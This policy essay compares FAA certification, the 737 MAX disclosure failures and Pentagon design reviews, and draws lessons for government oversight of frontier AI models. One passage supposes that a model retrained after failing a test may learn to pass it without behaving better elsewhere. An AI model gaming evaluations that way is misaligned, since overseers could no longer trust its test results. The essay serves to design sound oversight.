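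The FAA already has rules for conventional airplanes and helicopters. Electric air taxis do not fit those rules because they take off vertically like a helicopter and then cruise on wings like an airplane. When Joby Aviation, a company in Santa Cruz, California, applied to certify one in November 2018, the FAA had no complete set of rules for such an aircraft. Eight years later, Joby still has no type certificate.

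### The five phases

The FAA's instructions to its staff, *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), divide type certification into five phases. The Type Certification Board, a team of FAA managers, meets with the company to move the project into its next phase or to resolve whatever is delaying it.

During conceptual design, the company briefs FAA staff on the aircraft. Together they draw up a preliminary list of the rules that apply and a plan for settling the hardest questions. The FAA has little to decide yet, but its staff learn what is unusual about the design.

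The second phase, requirements definition, begins once the company has applied. The FAA assigns a project manager, makes an initial risk assessment and establishes the certification basis, the rules for this particular aircraft. If the published rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA can write extra requirements for that design, called special conditions. It can also grant an exemption, or accept a different feature if it is as safe as the one a rule requires.

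FAA staff use issue papers to record how they and the company negotiate and resolve open questions. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard issue papers. The G-1 paper identifies the certification basis, the G-2 paper covers how the FAA will determine compliance, and the G-3 paper deals with environmental matters. For a new kind of aircraft, the G-1 paper is slower to complete than the other two because the company and the FAA negotiate the criteria over several rounds, and the company has to support its proposals with large amounts of data.

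An application is valid for five years for transport-category aircraft, which include airliners, and for three years for everything else. A company that runs out of time can ask for an extension, but it may then have to meet newer rules. Before the deadline, it has some protection from late policy changes. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017), which the FAA prepared with the trade associations AIA, AEA and GAMA, tells FAA staff to apply such changes only for particular reasons, such as a change in the design or a feature that may be unsafe.

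In the third phase, compliance planning, the company gives the FAA a certification plan. For each regulation, the company states whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. FAA staff judge whether the method is technically sound and agree on a schedule. If the design later changes, the company may have to revise the plan and get the FAA to accept it again.

The plan also sets out who checks what. The applicant "shows" that the aircraft meets a rule, and the FAA "finds" that it does. The FAA keeps some findings for its own engineers and delegates others to designees, whom the manufacturer may be paying. It can also accept some of the company's results without a separate finding. The choice depends on the risk and on how well the company has handled such work before. The guide from AIA, AEA, GAMA and the FAA quotes a committee report that said the FAA or its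 designees were involved in nearly 100 percent of compliance activities, which the law did not require. The guide urges the FAA to reduce its involvement as companies prove themselves. It was published the year before the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which Congress examined the FAA's oversight of manufacturers much more closely.

Implementation, the fourth phase, involves the most testing. The company submits drawings, analyses and test reports, and builds prototypes that fly under experimental certificates. Before an official test, inspectors check that the test article matches the drawings, so that the results are good evidence about the design. FAA staff watch tests on the bench and on the ground. The agency then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, and its own pilots fly the aircraft. If the design complies with the regulations, the board holds a final meeting and the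 FAA issues the type certificate.

If an aircraft fails a test, the company has to revise the design. Suppose an air taxi must hover safely in a 17-knot wind from any direction, but it starts to drift when the wind comes from behind. The company might change the flight software or the propellers. It would then update its drawings and, if necessary, the certification plan, have inspectors check the altered aircraft, and repeat the flight test. The Congressional Research Service notes that a project may go through several rounds of redesign and retesting before the FAA is satisfied.

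In the last phase, after certification, FAA staff complete a report on their inspections and flight tests, and the company supplies maintenance instructions and helps correct any defects that turn up in service. A type certificate does not expire. It covers only the design, so the factory needs a separate production certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a public guide to certification, lists seven phases because it includes factory approval.

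### Writing the rules for Joby's aircraft

Joby's aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers. It has a wing, a V-shaped tail and six electric engines whose propellers tilt upward for takeoff and forward for cruising. Special conditions work well for an unusual feature on an otherwise ordinary airplane, but the way this aircraft flew was new. The FAA treated it as a "special class", which let the agency take some requirements from its existing regulations and write the rest.

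The result was the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), a set of rules for Joby's model alone. Many of the rules come unchanged from the regulations for small airplanes, engines and propellers. Others are new and have numbers beginning with "JS4". The FAA published a draft in November 2022, four years after Joby applied, and the final version in March 2024. By then Joby's application, which was valid for three years, had run out. The FAA extended it and moved the date of the certification basis to June 2022.

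Forty-six organizations and individuals commented on the draft, including Joby's competitors Archer and Beta, a pilots' union, and regulators from Europe, Brazil, Japan and China. Several wanted the FAA to adopt Europe's rules for such aircraft. The FAA declined, but it changed a good deal in response to other comments.

The most instructive change concerned engine failure. The draft used the phrase "critical loss of thrust", which came from older rules that assumed a failed engine would simply stop. Joby's flight computer controls the aircraft partly by adjusting its propellers, so a fault could also produce too much thrust or leave a propeller pointing the wrong way. Commenters found the phrase confusing. The FAA agreed it was inadequate and replaced it with "critical change of thrust", which covers changes in both the amount and the direction of thrust.

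The FAA also had to find an equivalent for the ways older kinds of aircraft land without power. An airplane can glide, and a helicopter can descend with its rotor still turning in the airflow. Joby's aircraft must be capable of a "controlled emergency landing", in which it can still steer toward a landing area and protect its occupants from serious injury. The 17-knot wind in the earlier example is also a real requirement. The draft only required safe landings in wind, and the FAA took the number from its helicopter rules after commenters asked for a minimum.

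Most of the new rules state a required result and let the company propose how to prove that its aircraft meets it. The FAA had not accepted any industry standard for proving this with such aircraft. It said it would settle the methods through issue papers, so negotiation continued after the rules were published.

### Joby's progress since 2022

Joby has repeatedly moved its launch date. In November 2022, it put off commercial service until 2025, partly because it was waiting for another set of FAA rules, according to FLYING's *FAA Reveals Airworthiness Criteria for Joby’s JAS4-1*. The FAA issued its rules on pilots and operations for these aircraft two years later.

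Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025) announced that the company had switched on the first aircraft built for the FAA's flight tests, which it expected to begin in 2026. In July 2026, Joby still planned commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*.

By November that had slipped to 2027. Joby has completed several certification tests. It expects to finish its own flight tests and train FAA pilots on the aircraft in the first half of 2027, before those pilots begin their official flights. It has given no date for a type certificate (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Archer, whose target has also slipped to 2027, had not yet completed a piloted transition from vertical to winged flight.

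Joby's announcements can make certification sound closer than it is. Moadel (2026), in *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026*, reports that the company is in the "fifth and final stage" of certification, but those stages are counted differently from the FAA's five phases. Joby's current tests belong to the FAA's fourth phase, implementation.

The missing rulebook explains only part of the delay. Joby got its final design rules in March 2024, and 32 months later the FAA's pilots had not begun their official flights. Some of that time may have gone to issue papers about test methods, but Joby also had to build the aircraft and run the tests.

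### Complaints about issue papers, and the 2026 bills

At a House subcommittee hearing in December 2025, air taxi executives complained that the FAA had not identified standards for novel designs and that its process was opaque. The subcommittee's chairman, Troy Nehls, noted that no company had a certified aircraft yet. That was still true in the United States in July 2026, although China's regulator had fully certified two such aircraft. It is hard to tell from this whether the FAA is too slow or the Chinese reviews were less demanding.

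Two companion bills, S. 3885 and H.R. 7553, would respond to these complaints. Within 180 days, the FAA would have to publish a plan with a stable policy on subjects that often come up in issue papers, so that it doesn't have to renegotiate them with each company. Within 270 days, it would have to set expected time ranges for steps such as writing an issue paper or responding to a proposed test method. It would also have to set expectations for how quickly companies answer its questions. New guidance would separate routine findings from safety-critical ones when the FAA decides what to delegate.

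The Senate commerce committee passed an amended version on July 22, 2026, with three votes against. That version made the time ranges explicitly non-binding. The House bill was still awaiting committee action at the start of August, Inman and colleagues reported.

A stable policy would probably help later applicants most, because the FAA can reuse what it worked out for Joby. Its July 2025 guidance already offers other manufacturers the choice of two performance levels that it created for Joby after comments on the draft. The bills would do less for a company whose aircraft raises a new question, because the FAA could exclude complex issues from the time ranges at its discretion, and those issues are likely to take longest.

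### Negotiating rules for an AI model

The part of aircraft certification closest to what frontier AI needs is the rulebook written for a single novel product. Suppose a developer plans a model that will work unsupervised for a week and manage copies of itself. The developer and CAISI could go through the existing tests, keep the ones that still apply and write new ones for the copies. They could record disagreements in something like an issue paper. The developer could still release the model with a question unresolved, but officials would know what the question was.

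The FAA could keep the requirements for Joby's aircraft manageable because Joby had declared what the aircraft was for. When commenters pointed out that the draft covered aerobatics and operations on water, the FAA removed those requirements, since Joby was not seeking approval for either. Tests for an AI model would have to depend on what the model can do, not just on its intended use. A developer that plans to sell a model to programmers would still have to test it for knowledge of biological weapons, because if the model has that knowledge, some users will ask for it.

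The order of the phases is also a problem for AI. FAA staff can see tilting propellers in the first briefing, long before anyone flies the aircraft, but an AI model's abilities may become clear only after training. Officials would therefore need a right to add tests when an early version shows an ability nobody had planned for.

The FAA took five years and four months to finish Joby's rules. At that pace, rules for AI models, such as approved test methods, would have to carry over from one model to the next. The FAA did something similar when it said Joby's criteria would also cover another aircraft model added to the same certificate, as long as they remained appropriate. The first agreement might still take many months, but later ones would only need to cover what had changed.

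The expiry date on applications is also worth copying. Until that date, a company has fixed rules to design to, but it can't rely on them forever. For AI, an agreement would have to expire much sooner than three years, perhaps after six months. A model still unreleased by then would have to meet the current tests.

Public comment would be useful even though it takes time. Joby's competitors and foreign regulators knew enough to find weaknesses in the FAA's draft, and other AI developers could do the same for a draft set of tests. Officials could publish the criteria and keep the test questions secret.

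AI developers already alternate between training and testing, so sending a model back for changes would be quicker than redesigning an aircraft, but less reliable. If a redesigned aircraft no longer drifts in a tailwind, the fault is almost certainly fixed. But a model trained further after failing a test may learn to pass that test without behaving any better elsewhere. Officials would need to withhold some tests from the developer and run them only after the fix.

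## How a late design change went unseen in the Boeing 737 MAX, and the disclosure law that followed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes brought scrutiny to the FAA's practice of delegating certification findings to manufacturers' own staff. FAA staff had been meeting with Boeing about the aircraft since 2012, and some had flown it with the final version of the software, but the engineers responsible for judging the software's safety did not know how powerful it had become.

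### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to make compliance findings for the agency. Boeing calls the engineers who do this authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the public ahead of the company's. The FAA decides which certification plans they may handle, and it can delegate most of a plan while keeping the approval of a particular document for its own engineers.

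About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), which describes a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The office also dealt with other Boeing aircraft.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the MAX project went on. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

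In a 2015 survey, the inspector general found that many of Boeing's authorized representatives felt "undue pressure" from managers. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that none of the problems he identified then related directly to the MAX, but they seem to have persisted. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA after the crashes interviewed representatives who still doubted that employees could report safety concerns openly and without retaliation. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

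### How the software changed

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. It mounted the engines higher and further forward to keep them off the ground, which changed how the aircraft flew. In some steep maneuvers the nose tended to rise too far, and pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken, which FAA rules do not allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time.

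In January 2012, Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, which covers changes to an aircraft the FAA has already approved (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2020). That May, Boeing gave FAA staff a 482-slide technical briefing. Insurance Journal reported that two lines of text mentioned MCAS, which Boeing presented as a minor modification that worked only at high speeds.

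*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in internal documents for years but never told the FAA about it. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would react within four seconds, a figure taken from FAA guidance on a more familiar fault, in which the stabilizer's motor runs out of control. A sensor failure that triggered MCAS would also set off several warnings, which could make it harder for pilots to identify the problem.

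In mid-2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted that if they emphasized that it was new, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabilizer. They checked the plan with an authorized representative, one of the people the FAA relied on to protect its interests, and he agreed to it.

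Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. Senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of March 30. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it.

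Some Boeing engineers did raise concerns about MCAS. In December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set it off. The following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, engineers discussed whether repeated activations were a safety problem. They decided that pilots could cope and that no redesign was needed. Neither Boeing nor its representatives told the FAA about these concerns, and no rule specifically required them to.

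### Who at the FAA knew

FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the more powerful MCAS. The certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training told the inspector general they had not known about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*.

The FAA had originally kept for itself the job of approving two safety assessments that covered MCAS. It received one in November 2016, accepted it in December and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The Columbian reported that the FAA engineer who had reviewed the system safety assessment said he did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful when he recommended delegating the approval. The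 FAA certified the aircraft on March 8.

Two other documents never reached the FAA. In one, Boeing classed a failure of the sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. The other, a hazard assessment that Boeing revised after the redesign, included the finding about reactions slower than 10 seconds.

The MAX project produced 88 issue papers, but none was about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, believed that FAA staff would probably have asked for one if they had understood the software. It also thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. That seems plausible, because FAA engineers would have had less of a stake in Boeing's schedule, but it is far from certain, because Boeing's engineers had more information than the FAA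 and still dismissed the problem.

The FAA first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash and 22 months after certifying the aircraft. In a draft review that February, its staff concluded that Boeing's documents had been too unclear for an independent reviewer to understand the system fully. They still found no "noncompliances". FAA managers were still considering the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalized it.

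The Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. If so, better enforcement of the existing rules might not have prevented the failure.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the software by name and described it as new. It also told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times that it had expanded MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in test flights. The committee accepts much of this. But Boeing's former chief engineer for the MAX told committee staff that such a change would require updated certification plans, and the international panel found that Boeing had not updated them to describe MCAS at low speeds.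 An official who heard that MCAS now worked at lower speeds might not have realized that it could also move the stabilizer four times as far.

### The disclosure law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One of its provisions, 49 U.S.C. 44704(e), directs the FAA to make manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about transport-category airplanes, including airliners. It covers both applicants for type certificates and companies that already hold them. It applies "notwithstanding a delegation", so a company should not be able to satisfy it merely by informing its own authorized representatives. The information includes:

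- how a system works and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path or speed, or operate a safety-critical control, without a command from the crew;
- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle;
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling problem that the company needs software to correct in order to meet the rules;
- safety assessments of these automatic systems, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

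MCAS clearly fits the first and fourth items. The third depends on the company's own judgment, so it might not have caught MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in four seconds, and so had rated the failure as less serious.

Companies must also disclose new information, and changes to a design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what they have already submitted. Under the FAA's March 2026 notice to applicants and staff, N 8110.120 (*Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*), a change meets that standard if it could affect a demonstration that the aircraft meets a rule, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's level of involvement, including what it delegates. The 2016 redesign of MCAS would have qualified on at least the last two grounds. It undermined assumptions about pilots and training, and the FAA was about to delegate approval of the safety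 assessments based on outdated information.

The statute also requires milestones during certification at which FAA staff check whether a system has changed enough to count as novel or unusual. The FAA suggests writing these milestones into the certification plan as "gates" that coincide with events such as the submission of hazard assessments, software documents or minimum training requirements.

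Between milestones, companies should tell the FAA once a change is "more likely than not" to be part of the design, or once something they submitted earlier is no longer valid. They need not report speculative ideas. By this standard, Boeing should have reported the new MCAS no later than March 30, 2016, when its managers approved it.

Boeing's 787 shows why the timing matters. Boeing removed copper foil that protected the fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before seeking approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change in February 2019, but FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. An FAA official told the House committee's staff that the managers were under great pressure to agree because Boeing could by then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars.

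In March 2026, more than five years after Congress passed the law, the FAA was still writing the regulation to implement it. The FAA's interim notice expires in March 2027 and, by its own terms, does not have the force of law. In the notice, the FAA maintains that existing rules already require applicants to supply safety-critical information, even if they don't label it that way. But the inspector general found that Boeing followed the established process, which is a reason to doubt that those rules are enough. The law also doesn't cover aircraft outside the transport category, such as Joby's air taxi.

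A duty on manufacturers also does not guarantee that information reaches the right person inside the FAA, where test pilots had information that engineers lacked. Two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021 remain open. One is to keep formal records of approvals by the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that agreed to take MCAS out of the manual.

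### A duty to update for a model in training

Officials with early access to an AI model could easily end up in the FAA's position. Suppose CAISI tests an early checkpoint and finds that it is poor at hacking. After two more months of training, the model is very good at it. The developer mentions "improved coding performance" in a long briefing to a different team at CAISI. Officials have had access throughout, but those responsible for cybersecurity are still relying on the old result.

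The FAA's definition would suit AI better than a duty to report every change, because it depends on how a change affects earlier disclosures. Training changes a model's weights constantly, so a duty to report every change would be useless. For AI, the duty might read: "A developer must tell the reviewing office when a decision, test result or other evidence means that an earlier statement about a model's abilities, safeguards or use may no longer hold." This would cover a checkpoint that can do something its predecessor couldn't, or a decision to give the model to thousands of employees after telling officials that only a small team would use it. If officials had relied on the developer's own tests because the model seemed weak, the developer would also have to tell them when it no longer seemed weak.

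The "more likely than not" test would work for decisions, such as removing a filter or giving the model access to the internet, but not for abilities that nobody planned. Those need a deadline that starts when the developer finds them. A few days seems feasible, given that Anthropic's internal review of Claude Mythos Preview took 24 hours. The quarterly reports that California and New York accept could arrive long after employees have begun using the model.

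Boeing knew how far MCAS could move the stabilizer because its engineers had set that limit. An AI developer has to test a model to discover its new abilities, and a duty to report what it finds could discourage it from testing. The agreement with officials would therefore need to make the developer repeat the earlier tests at set milestones, perhaps at the end of pre-training, before the first internal use and before release.

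An update can also be true and still hide how much has changed. Boeing could truthfully call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim, and an AI developer could do the same by calling a far more capable model a minor upgrade. Developers should have to report old and new test results side by side, whether or not they consider the difference dangerous. Each update should identify the earlier statement it replaces and go to the officials who relied on that statement, so that they don't have to find a change mentioned in two lines among 482 slides.

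## How the Pentagon reviews a weapon system's design at fixed stages

The Pentagon usually pays for a major weapon's design as well as the weapon itself, so its officials can insist on seeing the work before they pay for the next stage. The contractor presents its design to the government's program manager, engineers and future users at a series of technical reviews. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) lists what should be ready for each one. A program should hold a review when the design is ready, not just because the scheduled date has arrived. The military service picks a chair, who decides when the review is complete.

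The reviews inform three funding decisions, called milestones. At Milestone A, officials fund work on unproven technologies and a preliminary design. At Milestone B they commit to full development, and at Milestone C they commit to the first production units.

### From requirements to production

Suppose the Navy wants a drone that can refuel fighters 500 miles from an aircraft carrier. At the system requirements review, which follows Milestone A, the contractor shows that it understands what the Navy wants. It brings an engineering plan, a schedule and a list of technical risks. Officials check that each requirement is specific enough to test, such as a number of pounds of fuel delivered at 500 miles rather than "plenty of fuel". If the review goes well, the contractor starts the initial design.

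For the system functional review, the contractor divides the job among the drone's main parts and states how it will prove that each part does its share. The program office then takes control of this description, so the contractor can no longer change it alone. Pentagon policy requires at least one of these first two reviews.

Before the preliminary design review, the contractor must deal with every action item from earlier reviews. At the review, it presents the basic architecture, such as the size of the tanks and how the control station communicates with the drone. It also presents an updated cost estimate, a draft test plan and analyses of possible hazards, including those from any artificial intelligence on board. If the chair is satisfied, detailed design can begin.

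The preliminary design review is the review tied most firmly to funding. By law, a major program can't pass Milestone B without this review and a formal assessment of it, unless the Pentagon waives the requirement for national security reasons. The Pentagon's research and engineering office makes the assessment for programs that the Pentagon's central leadership oversees directly, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The military service makes it for other major programs.

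At the critical design review, officials check whether the design has stopped changing. As a general rule, 75 to 90 percent of the production-quality drawings and software specifications should be complete, including all of those for safety-critical parts. The contractor supports these with analyses and prototype tests, but officials don't yet expect a complete working drone. After the review, the contractor may start building test aircraft and writing the software. No milestone follows immediately, but major programs need another assessment for the official who makes milestone decisions.

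A test readiness review comes before formal testing. Officials confirm that the drone, the test procedures and the test range are ready, so that the results can be used as evidence. Passing the review allows a test to go ahead but does not release a new stage of funding. After testing, officials compare the drone's measured performance with the specification.

The production readiness review supports Milestone C. By then the contractor should have shown that its manufacturing processes work on a pilot line, that its suppliers can deliver, and that the drone fits the production budget. The Navy buys a small batch first, and officials check a finished drone against the drawings before full-rate production.

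The Department of Defense acknowledges that contracts often reward companies for completing reviews, which gives some people "a strong incentive to call the review complete as soon as possible". The guidebook's only remedy is for the chair and the lead engineer to use objective judgment.

### What the contract buys

Officials get their access through the contract. It lists which documents are due and when, and it should set the entry conditions for the reviews. It may also provide for government staff in the contractor's plant or require notices of safety defects. If the program office forgets to ask for something, it may have to buy it later at a price the contractor sets.

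Officials also need the right to use the technical data they receive. Under long-standing procurement rules, the government can generally use the data as it likes if it paid for all of the development. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower, and it usually can't give the data to a competitor to make the part. For the MQ-25 Stingray, the Navy's refueling drone built by Boeing, program officials are now buying rights to documents that describe how the aircraft's systems connect, so that other companies can compete for future upgrades.

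How much the government learns about costs depends on the type of contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the company must report its allowable costs because the government repays them. The MQ-25's development contract has a fixed price, and officials told auditors that they therefore had no data on what the aircraft actually cost to build. The officials are trying to get better data as they buy spare parts. A fixed price protects the government from some overruns but can give officials less warning of them.

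Even a contract that reimburses a company's costs does not guarantee the government good information. The Navy has such a contract with L3Harris for a radar-jamming pod, but the program office couldn't say how much of the software was finished because the company had not supplied the data.

### What auditors know about starting too early

These examples come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO has argued for years that the Pentagon should not pay for the next stage until it knows enough about the current one. For an ordinary weapon, GAO's benchmark is a stable design by the critical design review, and the rule about drawings comes from that benchmark. For ships, GAO wants the builder to complete the basic and functional design, including a 3D model, before construction starts, and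 to finish the detailed design of each block of the ship before building that block. GAO took this standard from leading commercial shipbuilders.

The 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs: 75 major programs, 23 on a faster route called the middle tier, and six still being planned. GAO also sent questionnaires to 72 programs. The average time for a major program to deliver a capability is now more than 12 years, up from a year earlier. GAO expects the average to rise further, because several programs have delayed tests and reviews without moving their delivery dates.

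The middle tier gives the clearest evidence about readiness. Its programs are supposed to finish within five years, which leaves little time to invent new technology. Yet 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. Nine that started with several immature technologies made limited progress on them. Of the eight programs GAO examined that are still in the middle tier, seven have technologies that need more development.

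It is harder to say how much of the delay better reviews would prevent. The Pentagon accepts that investment decisions should wait for the necessary knowledge, and its guidebook cites a 2012 GAO study as quantitative evidence for this. But the most ambitious weapons probably start with the least mature technology and would take longest under any system of reviews. The figures for the middle tier show that programs that start unready tend to stay unready, but not how many years a program would save by waiting.

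Officials also let programs proceed when they know the work is incomplete. The MQ-25 first flew in April 2026, and the Navy approved the start of production in May, although developmental testing is due to continue until early 2028. GAO warned that this overlap could raise costs and cause more delay if the tests show the aircraft needs changes.

### The Constellation frigate

The Navy started its frigate program in 2017, after its previous small warship had disappointed on performance and cost. To limit risk, it decided to adapt a ship already at sea. In April 2020, it hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine to design and build a version of an Italian frigate, with the first ship due in April 2026. The Navy planned to eventually buy 20 for more than $22 billion.

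The Navy then lengthened the ship by more than 23 feet, rearranged the topside and developed a new machinery control system, a GAO spokesperson told Naval Technology. By then the ship was closer to a new design than to the Italian one.

GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) explains how the Navy misjudged the shipbuilder's progress. The contract called for 511 functional design documents, including drawings, diagrams and specifications. The Navy counted a document as 50 to 75 percent complete as soon as the shipbuilder submitted it, whatever its quality, so the design could have been counted as about half complete even if every document was blank. Some documents arrived largely unfinished, and a few had no design content. Navy engineers thought the shipbuilder had submitted them to meet contract deadlines.

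In July 2022, the shipbuilder was still answering more than 170 critical comments on one of the 26 documents supporting the structural design. The next month, the Secretary of the Navy certified to Congress that the basic and functional design was complete and approved construction. GAO accepted that the certification met the legal requirement, but the Navy had used a looser test of completeness than commercial shipbuilders use. The spokesperson told Naval Technology that the design was incomplete "even by the Navy's own metrics".

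By November 2022, three months after construction began, the Navy had concluded that the first ship would probably be late. By September 2023, the shipbuilder had completed 3.6 percent of the ship instead of the planned 35.5 percent. The shipbuilder couldn't finish the 3D model without approved design documents, and it needed the model to write instructions for its workers. By October 2023, the ship's estimated weight had grown by more than 10 percent, and the Navy later considered accepting a lower speed.

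A simple count of approved and unapproved documents would have been more useful than the program's scoring, though program officials said the scoring showed more. In February 2024, 18 months into construction, the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, or about a third. That April, a Navy review estimated that the first ship would arrive 36 months late, in 2029.

GAO recommended that the Navy measure the quality of the documents before starting on a second ship, and the Navy agreed. In May 2025, the program office declared the design mature, and in June it judged the program ready to increase production. But in September the functional design was only 87 percent complete. In November, the Navy cut the planned class from 20 ships to two and stopped work on four of the six under contract. It had committed over $3.4 billion to those six before the basic and functional design was complete.

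The Navy called the decision a strategic shift, while GAO considered it a predictable result of a flawed plan. In February 2026, the Navy also gave up the contract's fixed-price terms for the last two ships and agreed to reimburse the shipbuilder's costs, up to a limit. Officials were considering canceling those ships as well. The Navy now plans to buy a frigate from another company, based on a Coast Guard ship with as few changes as possible.

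The Navy's contract entitled it to every design document, and its engineers knew that some of the documents were nearly empty. But they put what they knew into a score that hid it, and the Secretary approved construction. At the FAA, by contrast, test pilots knew something about the 737 MAX that the agency's engineers didn't. The Navy also needed ships, which gave it a reason to accept good news, whereas NRC staff don't need the reactors they review.

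### Faster buying since November 2025

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a switch to what he called a "Warfighting Acquisition System", and the Pentagon published a strategy for delivering weapons faster. Officials are to manage weapons in groups with related purposes instead of one program at a time. They are also to fit test plans to the size and type of each program and replace the formal study of alternatives that precedes many purchases. In rapid prototyping, technology assessments could focus on whether the parts work together.

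Some of the changes could improve insight into weapon programs. The strategy calls for using technology maturation plans to oversee middle-tier programs, which would help with the problem GAO found there. Congress added reforms in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, including more emphasis on buying commercial products and services. GAO noted that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with similar aims. Most of the programs GAO surveyed also reported trouble with their acquisition workforce and were not replacing staff who left, so there may be fewer people to read what contractors send.

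Commercial purchases usually give officials less insight because the company has already designed the product with its own money. The rules are based on the assumption that a competitive market has tested the product's price and quality, so the seller generally doesn't have to submit certified cost data, and the government normally accepts the same software license as other customers. This works well for office software but less well for products that the military plans to use in ways other customers don't.

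"Other transaction" agreements are contracts that fall outside most federal procurement rules. Congress allows them partly to attract companies that would not accept those rules. The two sides negotiate almost everything, including audits, cost reports and rights to data, so officials get only the information they think to ask for and the company agrees to provide.

Officials can still get detailed information under these agreements. The Navy is developing a lightweight torpedo under one that reimburses the contractor's costs, and the program office could tell GAO that software accounted for $33.1 million, or 5.86 percent of the total. The frigate and jamming-pod programs had conventional contracts and couldn't provide a comparable figure. This is only one figure from three programs, but it suggests that what officials can learn depends more on an agreement's terms than on its type.

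Two other Navy programs are trying different ways to buy ships that companies have already designed. For its new landing ship, the Navy chose an existing Dutch design and bought a technical data package that includes 3D models. It plans to have a private manager hire the shipyards under terms as close as possible to a commercial contract. The program office says the government will keep oversight, but its officials also told GAO that the Navy's inexperience with this arrangement could make oversight harder.

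The Navy wants to create a marketplace for medium-sized uncrewed ships. It would decide which companies qualify by examining their designs, factories and business models and testing how well their vessels perform and steer themselves. It would then buy or lease only from companies that had qualified. Companies would open their work to the Navy to compete for sales, so the Navy could examine designs without having to fund each one.

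### AI developers as contractors

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its own as a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes. The company would adapt models to work with Defense Department data and exchange technical insights and performance data with the department. This would have given officials some knowledge of the prototypes and how well they worked. The full terms are not public, and nothing public suggests that the agreements let officials follow the training of the companies' general-purpose models.

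It would be surprising if they had. The Navy paid for the frigate's design from the start, whereas these companies had already built their models for other customers. Each company could earn at most about 6 percent of what the Navy committed to six frigates. The Pentagon could run something like a preliminary design review for a prototype it commissioned, and refuse to fund the next stage if the results were poor. It had no such control over the underlying model, because the next training run would be privately funded whatever the reviewers thought.

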